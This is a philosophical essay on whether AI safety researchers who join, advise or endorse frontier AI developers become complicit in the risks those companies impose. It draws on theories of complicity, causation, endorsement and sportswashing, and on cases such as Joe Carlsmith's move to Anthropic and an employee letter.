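After the September 2001 attacks, US government lawyers wrote memos arguing that the laws against torture did not protect large categories of prisoners. The most important came from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions bind other executive agencies. These memos could not bind a court, but they let the administration say that its own lawyers had approved the policy, and they let interrogators claim to have relied reasonably on official advice.

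Kutz thinks many of the abuses would probably have happened even if the lawyers had refused to sign. Perhaps the government would have kept the programme more secret, or offered more to staff taking a legal risk. He still holds the lawyers complicit, because their advice could have made a difference. Because the memoranda were so one-sided and overreaching, he infers that their writers were arguing for the policy and not just describing the law.

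This example supports a weaker conclusion than the one he draws. If the government would otherwise have needed tighter secrecy and bigger inducements, the memoranda affected how it carried out the torture. The example therefore shows that a person can be complicit without affecting whether a wrong happens. Larkin is a better example of someone who affected nothing, but it is much less obvious that Larkin shares responsibility for the burglary.

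Some of the torture may have taken place before the lawyers wrote anything. Kutz makes a limited case for holding them complicit in that torture too, because they ratified it. A person who approves an earlier wrong identifies herself with it and shows that she might be dangerous in future. Her approval may also be the only remaining evidence that she quietly encouraged the wrong beforehand. Kutz compares late approval to an attempt to help that fails because of its timing. He admits that criminal law has not recognised ratification as a basis for liability. He would recognise it only in well-defined contexts where the principal is likely to repeat the act and the approval makes repetition more likely.

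The restriction is sensible, but it weakens the argument. If approval matters because it leads to further wrongs, we could simply hold the lawyers responsible for their part in the torture that came later. The same goes for a researcher who joins a developer's board after a reckless release and says publicly that the release was fine. She may be wrong to condone it in any case, but the clearest reason to call her complicit is that she has made the next reckless release easier.

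### Making a difference through someone else

Gardner starts from Alexander Solzhenitsyn's remark that a courageous person may have to let a lie come into the world but must not let it come through him. Gardner is puzzled about how a wrong could come through someone if it will happen whatever that person does. He concludes that both principals and accomplices make a difference to the world, and that accomplices do so by affecting what principals do. For example, a man who leaves his toddler locked in the house for a month without food kills her. If he fails to stop somebody else from poisoning her, the poisoner is the killer, and the father is at most an accomplice.

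He explains why we need this distinction by looking at what it means for a reason to belong to someone. Suppose he has promised to submit a paper. Nobody else can keep his promise, even if an assistant posts the paper, so his reason for keeping it is *personal in respect of conformity*. Other people might still have just as much reason to help him keep it, by reminding him or making it easier. If they do, his reason is not *personal in respect of attention*, because they should take it into account when deciding what to do.

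Only the developer can comply with the developer's reason not to endanger people, but the rest of us may have to give that reason some weight in our own decisions. Someone who ignores it, and so contributes to the developer's wrong, is an accomplice. Philosophers disagree about how much weight other people's potential wrongs should get. Agent-relativists think that, other things being equal, I should care more about avoiding my own wrongs. Agent-neutralists, with whom Gardner sympathises, think I should care equally about wrongs others might commit. If agent-neutralists are right, merely failing to prevent a wrong can be complicity, because a murder I could have stopped mattered as much as one I might have committed.

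Gardner argues that this does not make everybody an accomplice to everything, because we are usually better placed to prevent our own wrongs than other people's, and we would waste a lot of effort watching everyone else. A stranger who reads about a developer's plans is therefore seldom complicit in them. A director, who sees the plans early and has a vote, could be complicit by failing to stop them, even if her name had never reassured anyone.

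Gardner also discusses the arms dealer who says that if he didn't sell the weapons, somebody else would. Gardner argues that even if a rival would have delivered the same weapons on the same day at the same price, the dealer can't offset his own sale against the rival's. He has to answer for his own sales in a way that he doesn't have to answer for his rival's, and he can cite the rival's sale as a justification only if he sold the weapons to prevent it. Arms dealers don't generally sell weapons for that reason. The same applies to someone who lends a burglar tools that he could have done without. She has contributed to this burglary, and she can't justify that by citing the one that would have happened without her tools unless she lent them partly to prevent it.

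The two philosophers therefore agree about many cases of superfluous help but disagree about help that never has any effect. Gardner follows English law in requiring that assistance actually assist and that encouragement actually encourage. By that test, Larkin would only have tried to be an accomplice, just as someone who shoots at a man and misses has only attempted murder.

### Contributions that might have mattered

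Lepora and Goodin take a position in between. They define complicity as a secondary contribution to someone else's wrong, and the contribution must be of a "causal (or potentially causal) sort". If a person's involvement is causally inert, they call it something less than complicity. Examples may include pardoning a wrong that is already over and, in some cases, deliberately overlooking a wrong committed in one's presence.

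In their view, a potential contribution is more than a bare possibility. As Reagle explains it, a contribution is essential if the wrong could not have happened without it in any suitably similar situation, and potentially essential if it would have been necessary in some of the ways the wrong might have come about. A back-up assassin is potentially essential even if the first assassin succeeds. Larkin would probably count too, since the burglars might easily have had no other lookout.

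Someone who socialises with a wrongdoer, condones the wrong or tacitly goes along with it is complicit in the scheme only if doing so contributes to some harm. If criminals learn that a witness won't report them, and commit another crime as a result, the witness becomes complicit in that crime.

Written out in full, the formula for blame that Reagle draws from their book has four factors:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

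Responsibility covers how voluntarily the accomplice acted and what she knew. Contribution covers how central her part was, how close it was to the harm, whether she could have reversed it, and whether she helped with the planning.

An example with invented figures illustrates how the torture lawyers differ from most safety experts. Suppose a lawyer scores the full 1 for responsibility and for badness, 0.1 for contribution, and 0.8 for shared purpose. His blame is 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9, nearly all of it because he shared the principal's purpose. If an expert who joined a developer to restrain it has the same scores but shares none of its reckless purposes, her blame is 0.1. All of that comes from her contribution, so her blame would be zero if she contributed nothing.

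The lawyer's score would still be 0.8 if he had contributed nothing. On Lepora and Goodin's definition, that score can't measure blame for complicity, so it would have to measure blame for something else, such as his attitude or his attempt to help. In any case, causation matters much more to the charge against a well-meaning expert than to one against a willing accomplice. The expert may also score less than 1 for responsibility if she had no idea that her name was having any effect.

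### Whether a bad intention is enough

A person can cause a wrong that would have happened without her. Suppose two gunmen who have never met shoot the same man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. If neither gunman caused his death because the other would have killed him anyway, then nobody caused it, which is absurd.

Some philosophers of causation deny that an effect has to depend on each of its causes. Others keep the requirement but apply it to the details, so that a person can be a cause of a killing by affecting how or when it happens, even if it would have happened anyway. The murderer's red shirt also affects the details but doesn't seem to be a cause of the killing, so defenders of this second view can say that affecting the details is necessary for causation but not sufficient. They then have to explain what else is needed, and nobody has an uncontroversial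 answer.

On either response, "it would have happened anyway" doesn't show that a helper caused nothing. Kutz has a good reply in the case of Larkin, who, on Kutz's version of the facts, didn't affect even the details of the burglary. Anyone who thinks complicity requires causation has to say that Larkin was not an accomplice. That seems acceptable, because we can still blame him for trying.

Giving up causation makes it harder to explain responsibility for harms that nobody intends to take part in. In an earlier book Kutz based complicity on *participatory intention*, the intention to do one's part in something a group does together. Jensen (2018), in *Complicity and the responsibility dilemma*, quotes his definition of a person's part as the task she ought to perform if the group is to realise its shared goal. This fits a gang or a firing squad, but not a hundred independent fishing boats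 that together empty a stretch of sea. Each skipper is trying to earn a living, and none intends to play a part in emptying it. If we hold the skippers responsible, it must be because of the effects of their catches. Safety experts who join different developers, each for her own reasons, are rather like the skippers if together they make the whole industry look well supervised.

Jensen goes further and argues that a participatory intention with no causal role can't make a person seriously liable for a group's wrong. He tests this mainly against a story from a philosopher who defends the opposite view. A criminal mastermind hires five people to rob a bank and kill the witnesses. One of them, a lookout, falls asleep. She contributes nothing to the robbery, but most of us feel that she bears some responsibility for the deaths.

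Jensen thinks the sleeping lookout seems complicit because we still assume that she contributed causally. The other robbers believed they had a lookout, which presumably made them bolder, and the mastermind must have had some reason for hiring her. So Jensen changes the story so that everybody knows beforehand that she will sleep through the robbery, and including her makes none of them more willing to go ahead. It is then hard to see what she is guilty of, apart from not calling the police, and if a call would have saved the witnesses, her failure to make it also mattered causally.

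He treats the firing squad similarly. One of five executioners doesn't know that her rifle holds a practice round. She seems as guilty as the others, but she has every reason to think she is about to kill an innocent prisoner, so she poses a threat. If she knew her rifle was harmless, we would judge her differently.

This argument has two limits. First, Jensen is writing about who may be killed in war, and someone whose intention is too feeble to make her a legitimate target might still deserve a good deal of criticism. Second, he counts posing a threat as causal responsibility, even if the threat comes to nothing. That brings him fairly close to Kutz, who says that complicity might be understood in terms of possible causation. Both accept that someone can be to blame for creating a risk that never materialised, but they disagree about whether she must also answer for the harm that other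 people went on to cause.

The causal side has the stronger argument in that dispute. Larkin and the unlucky Tally did wrong, but the principals achieved their results without them, and holding the two answerable for those results only makes the charge heavier. Lepora and Goodin's middle position is still useful in practice, because we often can't find out whether a contribution had any effect. If an expert did something that might well have helped a developer, it is fair to ask her to justify it even if no one has proved that it helped.

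### How credibility has effects

Someone who calls legitimation "non-causal" could mean at least three things: that the expert supplied nothing material, such as money or code; that the developer would have done the same without the expert; or that there was no causal route from the expert to anything the developer did. The cases so far combine these in different ways.

| Case | Supplied something material | Changed whether the wrong happened | Had a causal route to it |
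|---|---|---|---|
| Lending a burglar tools he could have done without | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tally's wire to the telegraph office | No | Unproven | Yes |
| The torture memoranda | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Shouting "shoot him!" at a deaf man | No | No | No |
| A well-known expert on a developer's board | Nothing beyond her work | Usually unknown | Yes, through what others believe |

Lending credibility usually supplies nothing material, but it does affect what happens by changing what people believe. A respected expert on the board can bring the developer a graduate student who would otherwise have worked elsewhere, or lead a legislative aide to stop pressing for a licensing law. Beliefs have causes and effects, so this is still causation. Tally also acted only by interfering with what somebody would find out.

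His wire is a closer parallel than a shout of encouragement, because it didn't influence the killers. An expert can likewise make a developer's project easier without making its managers more eager to pursue it. So whether recruits, donors or legislators notice her matters much more than whether the developer feels encouraged by her.

A traditional objection to tracing causes through other people in this way is that the student made his own choice. Lawyers often say that a free, deliberate and informed act breaks the chain of causation. In Kaiserman's example, a man lights the fuse of a bomb outside a house, the wind blows it out, and a passing arsonist relights it. Under this principle, the first man is not guilty of murder.

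Bazargan-Forward (2017), in *Complicity*, thinks that the principle rests on a bad theory of free will. He compares asking a friend to commit a murder, when there is a 60 percent chance that the friend will do it, with building a murderous machine that works 60 percent of the time. If the victim dies, he thinks the basis of one's liability is the same in both cases, even though only the friend has a will of his own. Gardner also believes that a person can cause something through someone else's free choice, although he would insist that only the friend is the killer. Moreover, the traditional principle applies only to informed choices, and a student who joins because he has mistaken an expert's attempt to gain influence for her approval hasn't made a fully informed choice.

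Even if a safety expert's name can help an AI developer, it may not have done so in a particular case. The experiments by Malhotra and his colleagues suggest that voluntary programmes can weaken demands for regulation, but nobody has tested whether a safety expert's name has the same effect. Critics who think complicity requires an actual contribution can usually say only that an expert may have been complicit. Those who think a potential contribution is enough can be more definite, but their accusation is milder.

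Complicity also depends on the expert's state of mind. The American standard that Kutz describes requires an accomplice to want the principal's wrongdoing to succeed, and an expert who joins a developer to slow it down wants the opposite. Under the British standard of the time, it could be enough that she knew her association would tend to help. That standard is awkward for safety experts, because they understand the danger better than most people do. An expert who says publicly that a developer may kill everyone can't plead ignorance of the risk, though she may not have considered how her association helped the developer.

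If complicity depended only on participatory intention, a director would be complicit in what the company does, but an outsider who signs a friendly statement wouldn't be, even if the statement brought the company many recruits. The director intends to do her part in running the company, and if its shared goal is to build very powerful AI, she may share that goal while wanting the company to pursue it more carefully. The outsider need not intend to take any part in the company's work.

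### A director nobody notices

Suppose a developer appoints a safety expert to its board without announcing it, and no journalist, recruit, donor or legislator ever learns of the appointment. Whatever else she does, she can't have legitimated the developer, because legitimation requires that other people know of her role.

The result changes if the managers are keeping her name in reserve. Even if the public has never heard of her, the managers might take more risks because they know they could point to her if a scandal came. In a matching case from Kutz, Tally gives the Skeltons a spare rifle in case theirs jam. Kutz says that if their own guns work, the spare is a potential cause of the death, not an actual one. Jensen's argument about the lookout suggests that even an unused spare could have an effect, since having it might make the Skeltons more willing to set out.

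A director could also be complicit for reasons unrelated to credibility. If she votes for a reckless release, or has the power to stop one and doesn't use it, she has contributed to it through her office. *Complicity and Conditions of Agency (2018)* suggests that a professional role can itself make someone complicit when the role depends on the principles of the organisation she serves. Its example is Konrad Morgen, a judge in the SS. The suggestion is most plausible when an organisation's basic principles are themselves wrongful, and most companies are nothing like the SS. But it does provide a way to criticise a director that doesn't depend on what outsiders believe.

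### One of twenty endorsers

Suppose that twenty equally respected researchers sign a statement saying that a developer acts responsibly, and that legislators drop a licensing bill because of it. Nineteen signatures would have been enough, so each signatory can truthfully say that the bill would have failed without hers.

In Bazargan-Forward's version, a villain collects money to hire an assassin, and hundreds of criminals send small donations. She receives far more than she needs, so no single donation was necessary, and one of them may never have been spent. He thinks every donor is still liable for the murder, because when somebody agrees to act on my behalf towards a goal I have specified, I can be liable for what she foreseeably does in pursuing it, whether or not I caused it. That may explain the liability of the donors, who were paying for a killing, but it doesn't apply to the researchers,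 who haven't asked the developer to do anything on their behalf.

The signatories don't need such an explanation, because their signatures had effects. If the list as a whole impressed the legislators, each name helped to impress them, just as each of the two bullets helped to kill the man. Only signatories whose names nobody read have a good claim to have caused nothing.

Considering only the outcome is also misleading. Suppose that before the statement came out, nobody knew how many signatures would satisfy the legislators, and every number from 1 to 40 was equally likely. Twenty signatures would then be enough with probability 20/40, and nineteen with probability 19/40, so each researcher who signed raised the chance that the bill would fail by 2.5 percentage points. If 12 turned out to be enough, her signature was unnecessary, but she couldn't have known that when she signed.

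How much responsibility the signatory bears is a separate question. Kaiserman objects to accomplice liability partly because it treats everyone who helps with a crime as guilty of the whole crime. He argues that people are partly responsible for a harm, according to how much they contributed to it. The signatory would then bear a modest share of responsibility for the statement's effects, though even that could be serious if the bill would have prevented a catastrophe.

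The case is hardest if a twenty-first researcher was waiting to sign if any of the others refused, because a refusal would then not have changed even the probabilities. This is the arms dealer's defence that someone else would have done it, and Gardner's reply applies here too. The researcher has to answer for her own signature, and she can cite her replacement only if she signed to keep the replacement out. An arms dealer can hardly ever say that honestly, but a safety expert sometimes can, particularly about a board seat, if she had some idea who the next person on the list was and took the seat because she believed that person would have asked fewer questions.

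## Endorsement, condoning and whether public dissent cancels them

Suppose a safety expert on a developer's board had a replacement waiting who was just as respected and just as polite to management, and that no recruit, donor or legislator ever acted differently because of her. If complicity requires a contribution, she isn't complicit in what the developer does. But many people would still feel that someone who believes a company is risking everyone's lives shouldn't have her name on its website.

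That feeling could have several sources. She may seem to approve of something nobody should approve of. She may also be misleading people who trust her judgement, or helping an outrage look like an ordinary business. Publicly disagreeing with the company would answer some of these complaints much better than others.

### Approving of a wrong

Liberman, in *But I Voted for Him for Other Reasons!*, defines endorsing something as supporting it in a way that affirms that you value it. She thinks an endorsement can be blameworthy even if it has no effects. One of her examples is rooting for a dog in a dogfight, which would presumably be just as bad if the supporter were at home.

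The complaint against the expert is that the developer wrongs people by imposing serious risk on them without their agreement, and that joining the developer expresses support for that wrong. Expressing such support is itself wrong, according to this complaint, whether or not it achieves anything. Archer and Matheson, in *When Artists Fall*, argue similarly that honouring an artist who has behaved immorally picks him out as someone we ought to admire, and that this can condone what he did. To condone a known wrong is to treat it as acceptable or forgiven. A safety expert who praises a developer's responsible culture, knowing what the developer is risking, could condone the risk in the same way.

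Condoning a wrong is different from taking part in it. In *Complicity and Moral Accountability*, Mellema (2016) distinguishes condoning a harm from enabling or facilitating it, and holds that a person must perform some contributing action to be an accomplice. He also distinguishes accomplices who are responsible for the outcome from those who are only tainted by the principal's wrongdoing. Moral taint is the idea that our connection with another person's wrong can stain us, making shame fitting even where guilt isn't. This idea could easily be extended to an expert who contributed nothing.

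An obvious objection to these arguments is that they concern the expert's own purity. Hill (1991), in *Symbolic protest and calculated silence*, describes the same dispute over people who protest an injustice they have no hope of stopping. Their admirers say that one cannot stand silently by. Their critics think the gesture is foolish if it helps nobody, and suspect the protester of a self-righteous wish to be, or look, morally pure. An expert who declines a harmless board seat to avoid association with wrongdoing invites the same suspicion, particularly if she might have done some good there.

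The retort works well against the worry about taint, because whether I am tainted is a fact about me, and people whom a reckless release might kill have little reason to care about it. It works less well against the complaint about approval. If it is wrong to root for the dog, it is wrong because of what happens to dogs, not because it taints the supporter. But this complaint applies only to an expert who approves of the developer, and often she doesn't. Liberman says that endorsement depends on a person's state of mind and not on what she does, so outsiders can't always tell whether she endorses something. An expert who joined because the company frightened her may endorse very little.

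Most experts who join developers probably endorse something in between, such as the company's safety research but not its part in the race. Liberman has a test for such mixed cases, modelled on the doctrine of double effect (the principle that a harm it would be wrong to aim at can be permissible as a side effect). A person may endorse something for its good features if she opposes the bad ones, rather than being indifferent to them, and three conditions hold: the good features are separable from the bad, they are significantly weightier, and nothing else she could endorse has the same good features without the bad ones.

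An expert who wants influence over a frontier company can usually meet the last condition, since she can't get that influence anywhere else. The condition is harder to meet for a researcher who only wants to do safety research, because non-profits such as Redwood Research and Apollo Research also do that work. Whether the good outweighs the bad depends on how likely a catastrophe is, which nobody knows.

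Under Liberman's separability condition, two features are separable only if the shared social meaning of one doesn't include the other. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how company leaders warn that their models could be catastrophic, then reassure the public that they are doing the research to build a benevolent version, which they say they must finish before someone worse does. If most people came to understand safety research at a frontier company as the reason the company is allowed to race, an expert could hardly applaud the research in public without seeming to applaud the race. The public probably hasn't settled on that meaning yet, though specialists who have heard the pitch many times may have.

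### Misleading people who trust her

A surgeon tells a patient that an operation is routine, though she privately thinks it has a one in ten chance of killing him. He would have agreed to it even if he had known this, and it goes well. He still has a complaint against her, because he relied on her to tell him the risk and she let him believe something false.

A recruit or a legislator might have a complaint against a safety expert who stays silent. Suppose they take her presence at the company to mean that she thinks it responsible. She doesn't think so, she can see that they will assume it, and she could easily correct them. If she says nothing, she has wronged them, even if they would have acted the same way had they known. This is true even if the developer has wronged nobody. If she joined without looking into its practices and they turned out to be excellent, she would still have misled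 everyone who assumed that she had looked. The argument therefore doesn't depend on whether developers commit a wrong or whether the expert made any difference to it, the two disputes that make complicity so hard to prove.

A safety expert who joins an AI company can argue that she never said the company was acting responsibly, and that strangers are responsible for any conclusions they draw from her taking the job. A safety researcher at Google DeepMind defended a similar view in an online debate with critics of AI companies. He thinks people should assume that anyone who publicly represents a large company isn't fully speaking their mind, and should interpret their words accordingly, though he admitted to feeling sad that some listeners to his own interviews might draw the wrong conclusions.

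The strength of this reply depends on how reasonable the conclusion was and who encouraged it. People don't assume that a baker's accountant is vouching for the bread, but they do treat a safety expert's choices as a judgment on the developer, and the developer may well have announced her appointment for that reason. Levy's argument that we have a reason not to create evidence we know will mislead applies directly to her. Liberman also thinks that a person who publicly endorses something problematic must do her best to stop those she interacts with from misreading it as support for the bad parts. This duty is limited, since nobody can correct every reader of a website. A famous adviser whose name was the point of the announcement has much more to correct than an unknown engineer, who has almost nothing.

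### Making the danger look normal

Fruh, Archer and Wojtowicz (2022), in *Sportswashing*, examine how states use sport to repair reputations damaged by their own abuses, typically by buying a club or hosting a tournament. Their main example is Qatar, which hosted the 2022 men's football World Cup in stadiums built by migrant workers, many of whom died during the preparations. Hosting can distract people from the abuses, as when the first page of search results for "Qatar" is all about football. It can also minimise them, so that people who hear about them think them less urgent than they are, or normalise them, so that some people no longer see them as wrongs. Fans' affection for a club extends to its owner, and they defend the owner as one of their own against outside critics. In 2022, for example, Chelsea fans chanted the name of the club's Russian owner during a moment of applause for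 Ukraine.

Fruh and his co-authors think that fans, players and managers become complicit in this way, because relieving the pressure on a state helps its abuses continue. They include among the complicit Newcastle United fans who harshly criticise the club's Saudi owners, because those fans still buy tickets and create the atmosphere that made the club worth owning.

This argument depends on effects, so it wouldn't apply to an association that had none. But the same paper describes another wrong, which it calls corruption, that doesn't depend on whether the abuses continue. The owner takes something that people rightly treasure and uses it as a mere tool for cleaning up a reputation.

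Much of this carries over to AI developers, but not the part about distraction. Football has nothing to do with labour law, whereas a safety expert works on the danger that the developer is accused of creating, so news of her appointment reminds readers of that danger. Critics such as Kayser-Bril, who care more about other harms, can still say that talk of extinction distracts from those. Minimising is a closer match, because the public hears about the danger together with the news that capable people are dealing with it.

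Normalising best fits the case of safety experts who join AI developers. When an expert says that a company's product might kill everyone and then goes to work there, outsiders could conclude that she doesn't mean it, or that taking such risks is normal for respectable companies. Reynolds, in *Complicity as Political Rhetoric*, suggests that people can be complicit in workplace bullying by helping to make it normal, even if they never bully anyone. There is also some closing of ranks in AI safety, or at least the conditions for it. According to Transformer, it would be hard to find a safety researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area without close friends, colleagues or lovers in the same office or at a frontier developer. These ties probably make it difficult to think of a developer as a wrongdoer.

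An expert who accepts a job at a developer has less of an excuse than Newcastle's fans, because she chose the job. The fans had no say in who bought their club, and many had loved it since childhood. Fruh, Wojtowicz and Archer, in *Fans and Fanaticism*, treat sportswashing as a way of exploiting that devotion. But a safety researcher may actually make the developer's models safer, whereas a striker's goals do nothing to improve Qatar's labour laws. The analogy with sportswashing is about how the developer uses the expert's name, and it doesn't help much in judging the value of her work.

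Corruption may be the most useful idea to borrow. Safety research helps the public only if people can believe its findings, including the reassuring ones. A developer that uses the research mainly as publicity makes it somewhat less credible, which also harms researchers who have no connection to the company. Transformer reports that the AI safety field already faces considerable distrust in some circles, though it attributes this more to the field's insularity and lack of formal review than to any misuse by developers.

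### Joining a company that might kill everyone

In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, where he had led a team investigating the foundation's main beliefs about AI, to help Anthropic design Claude's character. He explained his decision in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. One concern he addressed was that safety-focused people who work for AI companies signal more support than they feel, leading others to trust the companies too much. He said he wrote it partly so that anyone who cared could find out how far his own support went.

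It was limited. He put the probability that the technology would destroy humanity's entire future in double digits, and thought Anthropic had a serious chance of causing this or playing an important role in it. He thought nobody, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan for building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) safely, and that its benefits in medicine or the economy didn't justify the present risk. The only viable justification he saw for trying to build it was that somebody else might do so anyway. He thought a wiser and better coordinated world wouldn't allow any company, including Anthropic, to attempt it.

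He still thought Anthropic did more good than harm in expectation, though he was less sure of this than he would have liked. Frontier companies can do some useful things that others can't, such as demonstrating frightening behaviour in their own models or giving governments credible evidence of danger, and he thought Anthropic was unusually likely to do them. He also didn't think his decision depended on the company being good overall. He knew people doing safety work at institutions he considered much more likely to be harmful, and he believed they were right to be there. He acknowledged that his choice conveyed some information, since he felt more comfortable joining Anthropic than he would have joining some of its competitors.

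His commitments were mostly about his freedom to disagree. Anthropic would have to approve what he wrote about his work there, but he could publish on anything else, including AI, if he made clear he was speaking for himself. If he couldn't do roughly the public writing he wanted, he would treat that as a strong reason to leave. He would try to arrange his finances so that he could leave easily. He wouldn't feel obliged to defend the company, or to speak up every time he disagreed with what it did. If he came to think joining had been a mistake, he hoped to admit it and leave.

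This answers the charge of misleading people about as well as one could ask. Nobody who reads the essay can think its author considers Anthropic safe. It also answers much of the charge of approving a wrong, because he names the wrong and opposes it. In Liberman's terms, he endorses some features of the company and stands against others.

Public dissent does less to prevent normalisation, and may even make it worse. One reader said that Carlsmith's essay read like a complete justification for not working at Anthropic, followed by the opposite conclusion. A less careful person who believes only half of that justification may see a careful philosopher take the job anyway and decide that there's nothing to worry about in taking one. Candour also makes a person easier to trust, so an honest disclaimer can increase the credibility that person lends to the developer. Another reader called Carlsmith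 exceptionally thoughtful and earnest, and said that this made them feel good about his move.

The disclaimer might also have been more convincing if he had turned down shares in Anthropic. A reader asked why he was comfortable accepting them, arguing that someone whose work might lead him to say that a model was too dangerous to train or release should first make sure he wouldn't lose a fortune by saying so. He replied that the conflict of interest was real, that refusing the shares would remove much of it, and that it would also help if outsiders could see that he had no such conflict. But he said the sums were too large to turn down casually, because he could give the money away and he also cared about his family, his security and his freedom to fund his own projects. He planned to accept the shares for now and reconsider once he knew the job better.

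An Anthropic employee who holds shares said he had never noticed them affecting what he argued for inside the company, and that his friends and social position probably biased him more. Others pointed out that people often don't notice what influences them. Someone else observed that a shareholder's warning might be more credible because it goes against his own interests. That seems right inside the company, where he can tell colleagues that they all stand to lose together. It works less well with the public, because many people think companies talk about extinction to make their products sound impressive, and they would see a shareholder's warning as advertising.

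### Whether insiders should ask for everyone to be stopped

Some critics want insiders to do more than describe the risk. In the debate with the DeepMind researcher, his main opponent argued that a company saying "there's lots of risk" is hugely different from its staff begging the world to shut everyone down, themselves included. Many people at the companies say they take part only because others would go ahead without them. If they believe this, it would be natural for them to ask for everyone to be stopped, and elected officials have noticed that they seldom ask. Anyone who listens to cheerful interviews about technical progress will instead get the impression that the scientists have matters under control.

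He thought a brief remark would be enough. Before getting on to the technical material, a researcher could mention that the whole situation is crazy and that she would rather the world stopped. If her company wouldn't allow even that, he thought she should leave and say why.

The DeepMind researcher doubted that this would achieve much. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, already says such things, and the researcher thought a handful of less famous names would add little. He would have been shocked if more than 50 employees, out of thousands, had been willing to join in. He preferred to argue inside the company, partly to keep his influence there. He suspected that even if every alignment researcher resigned, companies could tell policymakers that the people who train models to follow instructions were doing alignment research, and few policymakers would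 know the difference.

His doubts are reasonable if the question is what will change policy, but they don't answer the complaint about misleading people. If what I said and where I work have given a listener a false impression, Hinton telling someone else the truth doesn't correct it. The demand for an explicit call to stop also goes beyond what honesty requires, because some safety researchers don't want everyone stopped and shouldn't say they do. Carlsmith supports a suitable global prohibition on superintelligence, but he hadn't signed a public statement calling for one because he wanted to think through its requirement of strong public support for lifting the ban. Several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed it.

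Staff also can't always say what they think. Companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI tightened their rules on what employees could publish from around 2022, according to Transformer. A former OpenAI employee said that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers and blog posts for unflattering implications and commented mostly on appearances. Researchers sometimes didn't start work that they expected to be refused permission to publish. A former OpenAI researcher said that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. Employees usually need permission to speak to journalists or on podcasts too, and the DeepMind researcher expected that anyone who used that permission to embarrass the company wouldn't get it again.

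These rules matter to anyone trying to interpret an expert's silence. If a company lets optimistic statements through more easily than pessimistic ones, its staff will sound more optimistic than they are, even if everything they publish is sincere. An expert who accepts such rules can at least tell people so, as Carlsmith did when he set out the terms he had agreed with Anthropic.

### A letter and a resignation

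In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". That is over twenty times the number that would have shocked the DeepMind researcher, although the letter's title suggests it asked for something milder than a complete stop. A company cannot easily dismiss so many dissenters as a few malcontents, or punish them one at a time.

Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. This could constrain them, because employees, journalists and legislators can quote the endorsement back at a company that later races ahead. It could also improve their reputations, because a developer that agrees with its critics looks humble and open. A recruit who was uneasy about joining may feel better if she learns that management shares her concerns. An employee who signed to distance herself from her employer would then have improved its reputation.

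The companies' later actions are better evidence than their endorsement. OpenAI's training pause in September and Anthropic's delay in November both required the company to give something up. But OpenAI was reacting to a failure of its safeguards, and there is no proof that the letter caused either decision. A sceptic can also point out that a company loses little by endorsing a slowdown it expects its rivals to reject.

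A resignation is harder for a company to absorb, since the expert at least stops adding to its credibility. But people also leave jobs because they are tired or have a better offer, so the public learns something about the developer only if the expert explains why they left. Even then, the expert's beliefs may not differ from those of people who stay. When a researcher resigned from Anthropic in 2026, Infobae's headline was that the company's chief executive had written the same thing as the researcher. If so, the public could learn from the resignation that the researcher considered those beliefs a reason to leave, while the chief executive considered them compatible with staying.

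Resignations seem to work best when many people leave at once over something the organisation could easily fix. Fruh and colleagues give the example of Raith Rovers, a Scottish football club that in 2022 signed a player whom a civil court had found to have raped a woman. The club's main sponsor withdrew the next morning. The captain of the women's team quit, as did directors, stadium announcers and commentators, and hundreds of fans said they would stop supporting the club. Within three days the club announced that he wouldn't play. Safety researchers who resign from an AI developer seldom have such a simple demand, or a sponsor that withdraws at the same time.

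### What a disclaimer has to do

People who stay can try to change what their participation means. Fruh and colleagues give the example of Tommie Smith and John Carlos, Black American sprinters who came first and third in the 200 metres at the 1968 Olympics. They considered a boycott but decided to run. On the podium they wore no shoes, to represent Black poverty, and each raised a fist in a black glove. They and the silver medallist, Peter Norman, who had worn a human rights badge in support, all faced recriminations.

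Their protest worked as a disclaimer partly because they made it while receiving their medals, so everyone who watched the ceremony could see that they objected to something. Carlsmith's essay is far more precise than a raised fist, but it runs to thousands of words and 25 footnotes, and someone who only hears that a well-known worrier about AI has gone to work for Anthropic won't have read it. If ten people learn of an appointment for every one who reads the disclaimer, nine still have the wrong impression. A director could ask the developer to include a sentence stating her disagreement in the announcement of her appointment, and a refusal would give her useful information before she joined.

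Someone who issues a disclaimer also has to say what they object to. In 2021 Norway's footballers wore T-shirts with the slogan "human rights – on and off the pitch" at a qualifying match for the World Cup in Qatar. Fruh and colleagues consider this a clear example of coordinated protest, but the slogan mentioned neither Qatar nor migrant workers, and few governments would claim to disagree with it. "I don't agree with everything the company does" has the same problem, since most employees anywhere could say it. An expert who says that she thinks the developer's latest release was reckless, or that the developer has no adequate plan for controlling its next model, tells people which part of the company's conduct she doesn't endorse.

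The need for some sacrifice is less obvious, because a true statement can inform people even if the speaker gives up nothing to make it. But when a person warns of catastrophe while drawing a salary from those who might cause it, many listeners will reason that she would act differently if she believed it, and they will give her conduct more weight than her words. She can make the warning more credible by giving something up for it, such as shares in the company or its permission to give interviews.

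A safety expert can also commit in advance to leaving under certain conditions. Carlsmith did this for his own writing when he said that being unable to publish would be a strong reason to leave, and outsiders can partly check whether he still publishes. He didn't name any release, accident or broken promise by Anthropic that would make him go. A director could announce that she will resign if the company releases a model over the objections of its own safety team. If that happens and she stays, people who remember the announcement will know that her name is worth little as an endorsement.

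## Open Philanthropy's grant and board seat at OpenAI, 2017 to 2021

When Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board in 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) published the questions it would use to judge the arrangement, but there was no public list of what would make him resign. The foundation would ask whether the partnership had made concrete differences to OpenAI's activities or changed the foundation's thinking, whether OpenAI was still among the few leading research groups, and how far the two leaderships agreed about the main risks. After three years, it would consider renewing the grant if OpenAI seemed to be a significant force for reducing risk, or if the foundation's involvement was "tangibly helping" OpenAI become one.

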